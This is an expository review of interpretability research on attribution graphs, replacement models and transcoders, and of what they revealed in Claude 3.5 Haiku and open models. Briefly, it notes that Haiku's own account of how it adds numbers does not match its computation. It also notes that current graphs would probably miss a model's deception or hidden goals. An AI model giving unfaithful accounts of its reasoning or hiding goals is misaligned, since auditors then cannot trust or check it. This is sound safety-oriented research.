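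The multiple-choice result supports the guess from March. The heads that carry the "B" edges attend to "correct answer" features. Part of the score comes from the query-side bias, so these heads always favor correct answers, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B, in some runs adding them to A or C, and took the results as confirmation. It is still only partly clear how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Its "correct answer" features drew on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features from the question, but error nodes hid most of what came from other tokens.

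Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The method traced the difference to the attention heads that carried information from the features on the word "banana", rather than to the features themselves. One set, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two fit, and another set, the discordance heads, does so when they clash. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side shifted attention from the first set to the second and changed "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

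The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", features for numbers spaced five apart matched the 5 and raised the concordance heads' scores. When the researchers changed the 5 to a 6, the signs of these effects reversed. Frozen graphs could not have shown this mechanism, because it consists almost entirely of which heads the model uses.

Each case study covers a single prompt or a small family of prompts that the researchers chose. Kamath and colleagues report no measurement for attention like the March paper's 20-prompt test of influence scores. They call the case studies first attempts and expect the heads they labelled to have other functions on other text.

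### Replacing the attention layers

The other strategy is to do for attention what transcoders do for MLP layers. One reason is attention superposition, the hypothesis that a single operation can be spread over several heads while each head takes part in several operations. If that is right, the table for one head mixes unrelated operations and shows only part of each.

Anthropic had tried this strategy too. *Progress on Attention*, an informal lab note by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes training a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate a real one. Some heads were interpretable, but training was difficult and the team set the approach aside. Multitoken transcoders worked better. Each of their features reads from one token and writes to others along a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When the team allowed each feature only one head, it needed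 two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, which supports attention superposition. But these features take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain those patterns.

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University that includes Xuyang Ge, got the full replacement to work. In April 2025, He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, introduced Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). A Lorsa layer reads the same input as an attention layer and learns to predict its output with thousands of heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The activation of head $h$ at token $i$ is

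$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,\big(w_v^h \cdot x_j\big)$$

where $A_{ij}^h$ is the head's own attention from token $i$ to token $j$ and $w_v^h$ is the direction it reads. Only the heads with the largest activations write anything. A Lorsa head is therefore much like a transcoder feature that can read from other tokens.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
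| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Original weights per layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa weights per layer | 18 million | 512 million |

He and colleagues wanted the queries and keys to be one-dimensional as well, but accuracy fell too far. Groups of Lorsa heads therefore share query and key matrices as wide as those of the original heads. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble reproducing attention patterns from one-dimensional pairs of query and key features. These difficulties and the two independent matches in the Mary Sue example suggest that heads choose tokens for several reasons at once, which would make short explanations of attention hard to find.

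On Pythia-160M, the team compared Lorsa heads with SAE features of attention outputs and other activations in an automated interpretability test. Lorsa heads scored better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and tied in 15. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads performed functions that the original model spreads over several heads. One Lorsa head that copies the word "you" draws almost equally on two of the original heads in layer 5.

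Llama's Lorsa heads for arithmetic show what the finer units add. On "36+62=", three heads bring the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three. Three more heads identify 62 in the same way.

### Attention graphs on an open model

OpenMOSS introduced Complete Replacement Models on 12 February 2026, according to the news list of its software library, *Llamascopium*. These models combine transcoders for the MLP layers with Lorsa for the attention layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia had added graphs that use both for Qwen3-1.7B in April. In these graphs, triangles mark Lorsa heads and circles mark transcoder features. Clicking a triangle lists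 the query features, key features and query-key pairs that contribute most to where the head attends. The Lorsa sets listed on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* have about 16,000 heads per layer, with 64 active on each token.

Unlike Anthropic's version, this design keeps transcoders for the MLP layers. But replacing both the MLP and attention layers risks the build-up of errors that Kamath and colleagues wanted to avoid. Replacement and completeness scores would show how serious that is for Qwen3-1.7B, but Neuronpedia's announcement gives neither, so a visitor would need to check how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes before trusting it.

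Each group was first on some points. In May 2024, Ge and colleagues showed which features formed an attention score inside a transcoder circuit. Kamath and colleagues say their closest predecessor did this for the indirect object task, which fits the Fudan paper. They count the systematic search for heads as their own addition. He and colleagues call Lorsa, to their knowledge, the first attempt to extract sparse, interpretable attention computations. Anthropic's lab note is undated, but it cites the March paper and describes attempts similar to Lorsa, so the two efforts probably overlapped. OpenMOSS was the one that published working layers, and its paper cites the March paper and Anthropic's work on attention superposition. The related-work section of Kamath and colleagues does not cover replacement layers like Lorsa.

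In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that nobody had reproduced Anthropic's attention method on open models. Since then, no one appears to have published a direct reproduction that uses SAEs on the residual stream and head loadings. The Qwen graphs address the same question with a different method. Other work still uses frozen attention patterns, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds its transcoder circuits the way Ameisen and colleagues did.

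Other researchers are studying attention without attribution graphs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns the interactions between pairs of features into readable rules, such as one that makes an output more likely when a certain pair of features appears in the text. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues look for small, interpretable subspaces where queries and keys align.

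A more radical option is to change the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) kept training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a penalty on every connection between tokens. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its possible connections and OLMo 0.44%, with loss targets only 0.02 and 0.04 above the original models' loss. In graphs with cross-layer transcoders, far fewer heads then carried each edge, so it was much easier to tell which ones mattered. But the graphs describe the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may reach similar predictions through different heads. In the paper's examples, the two models solve a copying task with very different numbers of heads.

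## August 2025 to 2026: who extended the library and trained new transcoders

Most of the work on attention graphs took place outside circuit-tracer, which still freezes attention patterns when it builds a graph. Between August 2025 and the summer of 2026, the library's contributors made it work with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and many more models, and other groups trained new transcoders that it could load. People outside Anthropic did much of this work, though several of them had ties to the company.

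### New versions and their contributors

Version 0.2.0 came out with the joint report of August 2025. It added support for CLTs, and Lin also mentions lower memory use and better text generation. Open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B appeared at the same time, so outsiders could build graphs with the kind of transcoder Anthropic had used on Haiku without training one themselves.

By November, Neuronpedia's website let visitors switch between Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and the Anthropic fellows' CLTs for Gemma 2 2B. The update, described in Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, also added a "Remix" button for editing a graph's prompt and generating a new graph. The site now shows replacement and completeness scores under each graph, so anyone can check whether the CLT's average advantage in the August tests holds for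 a particular prompt. The fellows published one CLT with 426,000 features, the same number as in the DeepMind set, and one with 2.5 million, which might score better simply because it has six times as many.

Version 0.3.1 followed in January 2026. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) credits the release to Michael Hanna, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and David Chanin. Fiotto-Kaufman works on NNsight, a tool for reading and changing the activations of a running model, and Chanin develops SAELens for Decode Research.

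Their main addition was NNsight as an alternative engine. The default, TransformerLens, has its own version of each model's code, so it can only run models that someone has added to it. NNsight works with the original code on Hugging Face. To trace a new model, the user writes a short mapping that lists where the library can find the parts it needs, such as the input and output of each MLP layer. Gemma 3, Google's successor to Gemma 2, needs this engine, and Neuronpedia began offering Gemma 3 graphs after the release. The three contributors also wrote dozens of tests for attribution, interventions and the new engine.

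Hanna and colleagues' documentation for version 0.5.0 also describes an option to start a graph from any direction in the model's activations instead of from a possible next token. For example, a researcher who has found a direction that separates true statements from false ones could use a graph to find which features push the model along it. This is useful when a single word doesn't capture the behaviour of interest.

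In April 2026, Hanna and Zheng Zhao added support for TopK PLTs so that the library could load the transcoders from a study of reasoning that Zhao and others had published at Meta. Lin and colleagues report that the library can now also load local features.

TopK makes graphs slightly harder to interpret. With ReLU or JumpReLU, whether a feature is active depends only on its own input, but with TopK it also depends on the other features. Suppose TopK keeps two features per token and three have inputs of 5, 4 and 3, so the third is inactive. If an intervention reduces the first input to 2, the third feature becomes active with a value of 3, although its own input hasn't changed. An attribution graph has no edge for this dependence, so a user who intervenes on a TopK graph may see other features become active unexpectedly.

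Since version 0.5.0 on PyPI is a third party's build, it may differ from the official release with that number.

### Who looks after the library

The workshop paper on circuit-tracer, which came out in November 2025, lists the code under the GitHub account safety-research. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues still described circuit-tracer as Anthropic's library. The documentation for version 0.5.0 lists the code under decoderesearch, Decode Research's account, so the code moved between the writing of the workshop paper and version 0.5.0.

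The documentation doesn't explain the change, but Decode had practical reasons to want the code. Neuronpedia's graph page depended on it, and Chanin was already contributing to it. Hanna and Piotrowski wrote the library during a temporary Anthropic fellowship, and software that other people use needs maintenance long after a fellowship ends.

Hanna, who came to the project as a funded outside researcher, appears to be the library's main maintainer. He worked on the January and April updates, and in July 2026 Neuronpedia thanked him for keeping the library up to date. Decode also has financial ties to Anthropic, which Neuronpedia lists among its supporters. Other supporters include Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which had given Dunefsky a grant in 2024.

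Work on attribution graphs seems to have slowed since April 2026. The menu on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists the circuit tracer as last updated that month, and the main announcements from May to July were about other tools, most of them from Anthropic.

In August 2026, Neuronpedia released its own engine. According to Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, Decode built it from scratch to run all of the website's production work, including circuit tracing. Lin expects it to allow larger models and longer inputs, which would help with graphs, since Neuronpedia had at first limited prompts for Qwen3 4B to 64 tokens. In his demonstration, the engine ran about seven times as fast as Hugging Face's standard software on a large DeepSeek model. Graphs may speed up much less, because the demonstration used another interpretability method and building a graph requires a backward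 pass for each feature being explained.

### Which transcoders are available

The library is only useful for models that someone has trained transcoders for. The table lists the transcoder sets for the main open models. A dash means that neither the library's documentation nor the release announcements give the detail.

| Model | Type | Features | Trained by | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PLT | 426,000 in total | Google DeepMind | July 2024 |
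| Gemma 2 2B | CLT | 426,000 or 2.5 million in total | Anthropic fellows | from August 2025 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PLT | — | Anthropic fellows and mentors | May 2025 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | 524,000 in total | Anthropic fellows | August 2025 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | PLT | — | Anthropic fellows | 4B by August 2025, the others later |
| GPT-OSS 20B | CLT | 131,000, probably per layer | probably Anthropic fellows | August 2025 or later |
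| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | PLT | 16,000 or 262,000 per layer | Google DeepMind | December 2025 |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | CLT | — | Google DeepMind | December 2025 |

GPT-OSS 20B is an open model from OpenAI. The fellows probably trained its CLT, since it is in the same Hugging Face account as their Gemma 2 and Llama sets. The set's name includes the number 131k. If this means 131,072 features, it is more likely to be the number per layer than the total, because it does not divide evenly among the model's 24 layers. The CLT would then have about 3.1 million features, a tenth of the number in Haiku's, and be the largest in the table.

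Among the models in the table with more than 2 billion parameters, only GPT-OSS has a CLT. Researchers studying the more capable open models therefore mostly have to use PLTs, whose graphs have longer paths and tend to lose more of their influence to error nodes.

The table leaves out some sets with narrower uses. Meta's study uses Zhao's TopK transcoders, and OpenMOSS trained transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B to go with its attention layers. Neuronpedia's Hugging Face account has held a set of skip transcoders for Qwen3 4B since August 2025. Lin and Chanin (2026) mention in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that Neuronpedia accepts contributions from outside researchers for its circuit tracer, so a small group that trains a set can have the website host it.

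### Gemma Scope 2

The largest addition was Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse networks that Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for all ten models in the Gemma 3 family. The models come in five sizes: 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Each size has a pretrained version, which continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which Google trained further to follow requests.

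Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists SAEs for the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at every layer of every model. It also lists two kinds of MLP transcoder for each layer, one with a skip matrix and one without. The team trained these networks with about 16,000 or 262,000 features, at two levels of sparsity for each width. For four layers of each model, spaced from 25% to 85% of the way through, it trained a wider range of sizes, including residual-stream SAEs with up to a million features.

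Instruction-tuned models matter for circuit tracing because they are the ones people mostly use. One of circuit-tracer's example notebooks traces the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with transcoders trained on the pretrained model, which may miss what instruction tuning changed. For Gemma 3, DeepMind provides transcoders for both versions, and it continued training the pretrained model's SAEs on the instruction-tuned model.

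All the networks use JumpReLU, but the training recipe differs from Anthropic's. DeepMind penalized the squared difference between L0 and a chosen target, and also penalized features that fire very often. A Matryoshka loss, named after the Russian nesting dolls, trains small subsets of the features to reconstruct the activations on their own. This encourages the network to keep general features instead of letting narrow ones take over some of their cases.

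The team recommends the transcoders with skip matrices for attribution graphs and calls the skip matrices "strictly beneficial". In the August comparison on GPT-2, they lowered the reconstruction error but didn't improve the graphs. DeepMind doesn't say in its announcement which measure it based its advice on. If it was reconstruction error, the two results agree, and a researcher who cares about graphs should still compare transcoders with and without skip matrices on a few prompts.

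DeepMind also suggests using 16,000 features per layer for circuits, since graphs for large models can take a great deal of computing resources. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 numbers, so a full set of PLTs with 262,000 features per layer has about 175 billion weights, which take up some 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Circuit-tracer converts such a set into its own file format on the user's disk and loads only the parts it needs.

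A narrower transcoder doesn't solve the separate problem of having too many active features. DeepMind's sparsest networks activate an average of 10 to 20 features per layer on each token, or 620 to 1,240 across 62 layers, compared with 235 for the Haiku CLT. A 20-token prompt would therefore activate 12,400 to 24,800 features, well above circuit-tracer's default limit of 7,500.

CLTs would reduce this repetition, but DeepMind trained them only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Its only stated reason for including them, along with crosscoders that read four layers at once, is to make the release more comprehensive than the first Gemma Scope. DeepMind probably stopped at 1 billion because of the computing resources that larger CLTs require. The 1-billion-parameter model has 26 layers, so its CLT needs 351 decoder blocks. A CLT for the largest model would need 1,953,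 each nearly five times as wide. With the same number of features per layer, it would have about 25 times as many weights.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announced that Neuronpedia was adding circuit tracing with both the transcoders and the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The circuit-tracer documentation for version 0.5.0 lists only the per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for Gemma 3.

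### CLT-Forge

DeepMind's release included trained transcoders but no way for researchers to train their own CLTs. Draye and colleagues published CLT-Forge for this purpose in March 2026. They work mainly at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. They argued that the open alternatives to Anthropic's unreleased training software covered only parts of the process. EleutherAI's library and Tigges's could train CLTs, but neither combined training with feature descriptions, graphs and an interface. Two smaller libraries were designed for models of about GPT-2's size.

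CLT-Forge has four main stages.

1. **Saving the activations.** The software runs the language model over the training text and stores the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers. It can also compute them during training, which saves disk space, but reading stored activations is faster. Storing them pays off only if training reuses each activation often enough to make up for the time spent writing it. Several machines can share the writing, which lowers the number of reuses needed.

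2. **Training on several GPUs.** In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a full copy of the CLT and works on different text. The CLT that Draye and colleagues trained for Llama 3.2 1B has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, or about 20 billion weights. At ten bytes per weight, the amount that training with the usual settings requires, one copy would take 204 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80. CLT-Forge therefore gives each GPU a share of the features, as Anthropic had done, and adds up their partial reconstructions. Split eight ways, the same CLT needs about 26 gigabytes per GPU.

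3. **Describing the features.** Each GPU takes a group of features, runs through some 10 million tokens, and keeps the passages that activate each feature most strongly. The software can also record details such as the language of the text. It then writes a prompt for a language model, which produces a short description of each feature. The results go into one database, because writing a million separate files would be slow.

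4. **Building the graphs.** CLT-Forge passes the trained CLT to circuit-tracer, which computes and prunes the graph and runs the interventions. Draye and colleagues wrote their own viewer, which they wanted to be simpler and easier to modify than Neuronpedia's. Users can group features into clusters there and intervene on a whole cluster.

CLT-Forge's sparse decoding saved time only when fewer than about 20 features were active in a CLT with 8 times as many features per layer as the residual stream has dimensions, or fewer than about 100 in a CLT with 32 times as many. The Llama CLT has 32 times as many, and its L0 (the number of active features) fell below 100 a third of the way through training, so sparse decoding could be used for most of the remaining time.

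The Llama run's 17 hours on eight H100s cover only training, not saving the activations or having a language model describe about a million features. The storage figures are approximate. Draye and colleagues report that their best method shrinks the data by a factor of up to 3.6, which would reduce 20 terabytes to about 5.6, not the 4 they quote.

They describe CLT-Forge as, to their knowledge, the first open-source implementation that can train CLTs on a billion-parameter model. That claim can apply only to the training code, since the Anthropic fellows' CLT for the same Llama model had been public since August 2025. They also claim that it reproduces the behaviour of closed implementations, citing reconstruction and graph scores similar to those of earlier work. For example, a GPT-2 graph for the text 'The opposite of "large" is' has a replacement score of 0.77. They did not test whether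 interventions on the original model have the effects the graphs predict.

### Tools that others built on the graphs

Some outsiders worked on the graphs themselves. Giuseppe Birardi's probe prompting, which Neuronpedia featured in November 2025, automatically groups a graph's features into supernodes by how they respond to short test prompts. On questions about US state capitals, its groups were easier to interpret than those made by clustering features by their geometry. The resulting small graphs had an average replacement score of about 0.54 and a completeness score of about 0.83. Features in early layers tended to carry over between prompts, while later features that promote a particular word were more specific.

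Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, built circuit-motifs, a tool that looks for small, recurring wiring patterns in attribution graphs. He borrowed the method from systems biology, where researchers use it to study gene networks. The tool works on any graph in Neuronpedia's format. Neither project needed to modify circuit-tracer, because both could work from the published file format.

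### How much people use the tools

In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that over 7,000 graphs had been made on Neuronpedia. Since then, the site's newsletters have described the size of the service but have not given a new count. In June 2026, for example, Lin and Chanin (2026) wrote in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the site was running more than 20 models for uses including graph generation.

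The count of 7,000 graphs is a poor measure of research. It doesn't show how many people made them, and a single researcher can request hundreds through the API. It also leaves out graphs that people built on their own machines, as anyone with a new model or a long prompt would have to. Many visitors probably looked at a graph for only a minute or two. If a careful analysis takes about two hours, as one user estimated, studying all 7,000 would have taken roughly seven years of full-time work.

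Published research gives a better idea of serious use, and few studies used CLTs. In their March 2026 paper, Draye and colleagues described applications of CLTs as limited and named two, Goodfire's greater-than study and the multilingual study of 2025. Abir Harrasse led the multilingual study and is also a co-author of CLT-Forge.

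## 2025 to 2026: what the graphs found in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in open models

In March 2025, Anthropic published its tracing method along with a second paper that applied it. The second paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), used the CLT with 30 million features to study ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders later tried several of the same prompts on open models.

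For each case, Lindsey and colleagues computed a graph, labelled and grouped the features, and then intervened on Haiku itself. Because they fixed the groups before intervening, they could not change them to fit the results.

### Capitals, rhymes and unknown names

Haiku's graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has two routes to Austin. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to activate "say Austin" features. The other route is a memorised link, which appears as positive edges running directly from Dallas to Austin.

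When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku continued with words that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". In swaps like this, the new features had to be activated more strongly when they did not represent a US state.

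Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line, where features for the rhyming sound activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". This surprised Lindsey and colleagues, who had expected Haiku to improvise, choosing a word that fit both rhyme and meaning only at the end of the line.

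The team suppressed both candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", and added a feature for "green" at one token after another. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The candidates also affected words earlier in the line. The "rabbit" features helped promote the word "like", and when the researchers suppressed them, Haiku wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which ends with the injected word but doesn't rhyme.

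*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) summarises a later study of rhyme planning by Hanna and Ameisen, which uses two conditions: the model must represent the word before writing it, and that representation must have a causal effect on the word. The "rabbit" case meets both. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the CLT had no features for the other planned words, or Haiku doesn't always plan.

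In the third case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's "can't answer" features are on by default, because any prompt formatted as a conversation between a user and the assistant activates them. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further, while features for well-known people and answerable questions suppress them. When the team switched on the "known answer" features in a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

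This mechanism may explain some of the model's false answers. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

However, activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Michael Jordan was not enough to make Haiku decline. Many of the interventions also needed large changes relative to the features' normal activations, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the circuit.

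### How often the method gave insight

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call this difficult to quantify, and it depends on what a researcher finds satisfying. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there, the researchers say, the explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does. They present the cases as proof that particular mechanisms exist in particular contexts, not that Haiku generally works this way.

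A trained person can spot the main mechanism in a successful graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, though interventions can take longer. The low success rate matters more for safety work. Lindsey and colleagues hope that graphs could one day reveal deception or hidden goals, but they warn that their current method would very probably miss the important computation. An auditor who found nothing wrong in a model's graphs would therefore have only modest evidence that the model was safe.

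Because Haiku's weights and its CLT are private, nobody outside Anthropic can rerun these experiments or check the one-quarter estimate on new prompts.

### The same questions in small open models

In the August 2025 joint report by Lindsey and colleagues, Hanna, Owen Lewis and Ameisen reviewed what the open tools had found. They reported that the replications recovered many of the original findings, with some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces. They also acknowledged that small models do less interesting things than Haiku, so their mechanisms are often less interesting too.

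The Dallas graph was much the same. Gemma 2 2B activates Texas features and then "say Austin" features, and shortcut paths also run straight from Dallas to Austin. The strength of these shortcuts matters because a model that relied on them wouldn't need to represent Texas. When Lin suppressed the Texas features on Neuronpedia, Gemma answered "Albany", which suggests that the shortcuts alone were too weak to produce "Austin". The test isn't conclusive, since strong suppression can push a model away from an answer as well as remove the support for it.

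Another group of results concerns grammar. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" has two readings. "The file" is what the suspect changed in "Because the suspect changed the file, he was arrested", but it begins a new clause in "Because the suspect changed the file was discarded". Linguists call sentences like the second garden-path sentences because they first lead the reader towards the wrong reading.

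Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used SAEs to find the features that determine which reading of a sentence a model prefers. Many of the important features represented grammatical structure, but some were shortcuts unrelated to grammar. Most of the active features supported one reading and a few supported the other, so the models seemed to give weight to both at once. The models did not reuse these features to answer follow-up questions about the sentences.

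According to the joint report, the same two researchers found features in Llama 3.2 1B that track where clauses end. Intervening on these features changes how the model continues the fragment. Transcoder circuits revealed features for "this token ends a clause" and "this token is the subject of the sentence".

Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen also found features for the letters in a word, such as "begins with the letter A" or "contains the letter i". These are especially common where spelling or sound matters, as in acronyms and rhymes, but they fit the task only loosely. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with dedicated features for "-ent". The models may really combine several imprecise rules in this way, or the transcoder may have split one rhyme feature into awkward pieces, as in the feature splitting that Ameisen and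 colleagues described. The three authors left this open.

### Addition: a lookup table or a helix

The doubt about rhymes applies more strongly to addition, because another method gives a different account. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Lindsey and colleagues' graph for Haiku has two parallel paths. In the approximate path, features that detect a number near 36 and another near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which works out the last digit, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

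Lindsey and colleagues call features like the one for 6 and 9 lookup table features, because each works like one entry in a memorised addition table. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, as taught in schools, but the graph for 95 contained no such procedure.

The lookup feature is also active outside arithmetic. One text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the next token should complete the year 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is the volume number plus 1959. The feature for 6 and 9 is active there. When the team replaced it with a feature for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9.

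Kantamneni and Tegmark have presented evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them by trigonometry. A simplified helix gives each number $n$ three coordinates:

$$n \mapsto \big(n,\; \cos(2\pi n/10),\; \sin(2\pi n/10)\big)$$

The first coordinate records the number's size. The other two place it on a circle that it goes round once every ten, so numbers with the same last digit have the same angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, for which a network can use identities such as

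$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 36 and 59, the angles are 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the angle for numbers ending in 5.

Both accounts give the right answer, so a correct answer isn't evidence for one over the other. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen suspect that transcoders "shatter" geometric structures like the helix. Training rewards a transcoder for reproducing an MLP layer's output with few active features, but not for preserving the fact that 6 lies between 5 and 7 on a circle. A transcoder can reproduce a smooth circle with few active features by dividing it into arcs and giving each arc its own feature, and the result looks like a table.

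The *Polymer* experiment doesn't settle the question either. If the two features stand for positions on a circle, replacing one with the other moves the representation to another position, which also turns a final 5 into an 8. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need a test where the accounts predict different results, such as moving a representation to a point between two digits, and only Anthropic could run such a test on Haiku.

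Part of the disagreement comes from how the two methods use prompts. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen call an attribution graph an execution trace, a record of what happened on one input. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Researchers usually find structures like the helix by studying many prompts together. The authors suggest merging graphs from many prompts, or training new kinds of replacement model that keep related inputs close together.

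### Greater-than, for the third time

The greater-than task allows a similar comparison in GPT-2 small, which anyone can run. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should predict a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found neurons that each suppress years before the start year and promote later ones. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoder features that respond to ranges of start years.

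Goodfire's researchers built a CLT graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 features that contributed most to each of the ten likeliest next tokens. They then ran about 100 prompts with different start years to see how each feature affected every possible end year. They described four greater-than features in detail:

| Feature | Effect of the start year | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | no clear pattern | above about 12, most strongly above 60 |
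| 407684 | no clear pattern | above about 15 |
| 451291 | no effect for some start years | mainly above 39 |
| 461858 | active only for 06 to 14 | from 10 to about 30 |

The first two features don't compare anything. Feature 425104 promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790, so on its own it only favours large numbers. Yet the texts that activate it most strongly are lists of dates, where it fires before the later years, and in one case before a date in Roman numerals. Goodfire's researchers couldn't fully explain the mismatch, but they suggest that a feature's effect in isolation may differ from its role alongside others. They also found a feature that promotes even end years after odd start years, which doesn't help with the task.

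The choice of prompt shaped these results. The first two features begin promoting end years just above 11, presumably because the researchers selected them with a prompt about 1711. A different start year would probably have produced different narrow features, and feature 461858 would not have been among them. The neurons in the 2023 study, by contrast, were chosen using many prompts.

Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen attribute the narrowness to the way sparse transcoders are trained, which favours features that are rarely active. The 2024 results fit that explanation, since per-layer transcoders also produced features for limited ranges. The CLT found relevant parts of the mechanism without guidance, as Goodfire had hoped. But a reader who had only its graph would learn a list of rules for years near 1711, and would have to study many more graphs to find the general rule already visible in the neurons.

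### Using graphs to detect mistakes in reasoning

Researchers at Meta used large numbers of graphs in a different way. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, asked whether the shape of a graph could reveal that a model had just made a mistake. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which solves problems by writing out its reasoning in steps. The method has four stages:

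1. They trained a per-layer transcoder for each of the model's 32 MLP layers on 10 billion tokens of text. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, and TopK keeps 128 of them active on each token.
2. They had the model solve problems, split its answers into steps, and labelled each step right or wrong.
3. They used circuit-tracer to compute a graph from the last token of each step, and pruned it to the nodes and edges that carry about 80% of the influence.
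4. They reduced each graph to a list of statistics and trained a classifier, built from many small decision trees, to predict the label.

The statistics include the number of active features in each layer, the average influence of the nodes, the share of influence from error nodes, the density of edges, and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output. The classifier receives no information about what the features mean. Zhao and colleagues describe the tracing as an adaptation of the path search by Dunefsky and colleagues, although the library Zhao's group ran uses Anthropic's later algorithm.

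Each graph covers only a small part of the computation. Zhao and colleagues allowed at most 4,096 feature nodes in a graph, which equals the number of features active on a single token (128 in each of 32 layers). For a 100-token text, the graph can include at most about 1% of the active features, chosen for their influence on the output.

The researchers used three sets of problems. Two consisted of generated expressions, one in true-or-false logic and one in arithmetic with single-digit numbers. They kept a step from these sets only if a larger language model acting as judge and a program that evaluated the expression gave it the same label. The third set was GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, for which they had only the judge. They discarded every step after the first mistake, since a correct calculation that starts from a wrong number is hard to label. On a sample of the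 generated problems, people agreed with the judge on 84.1% of steps and with one another on 87.3%.

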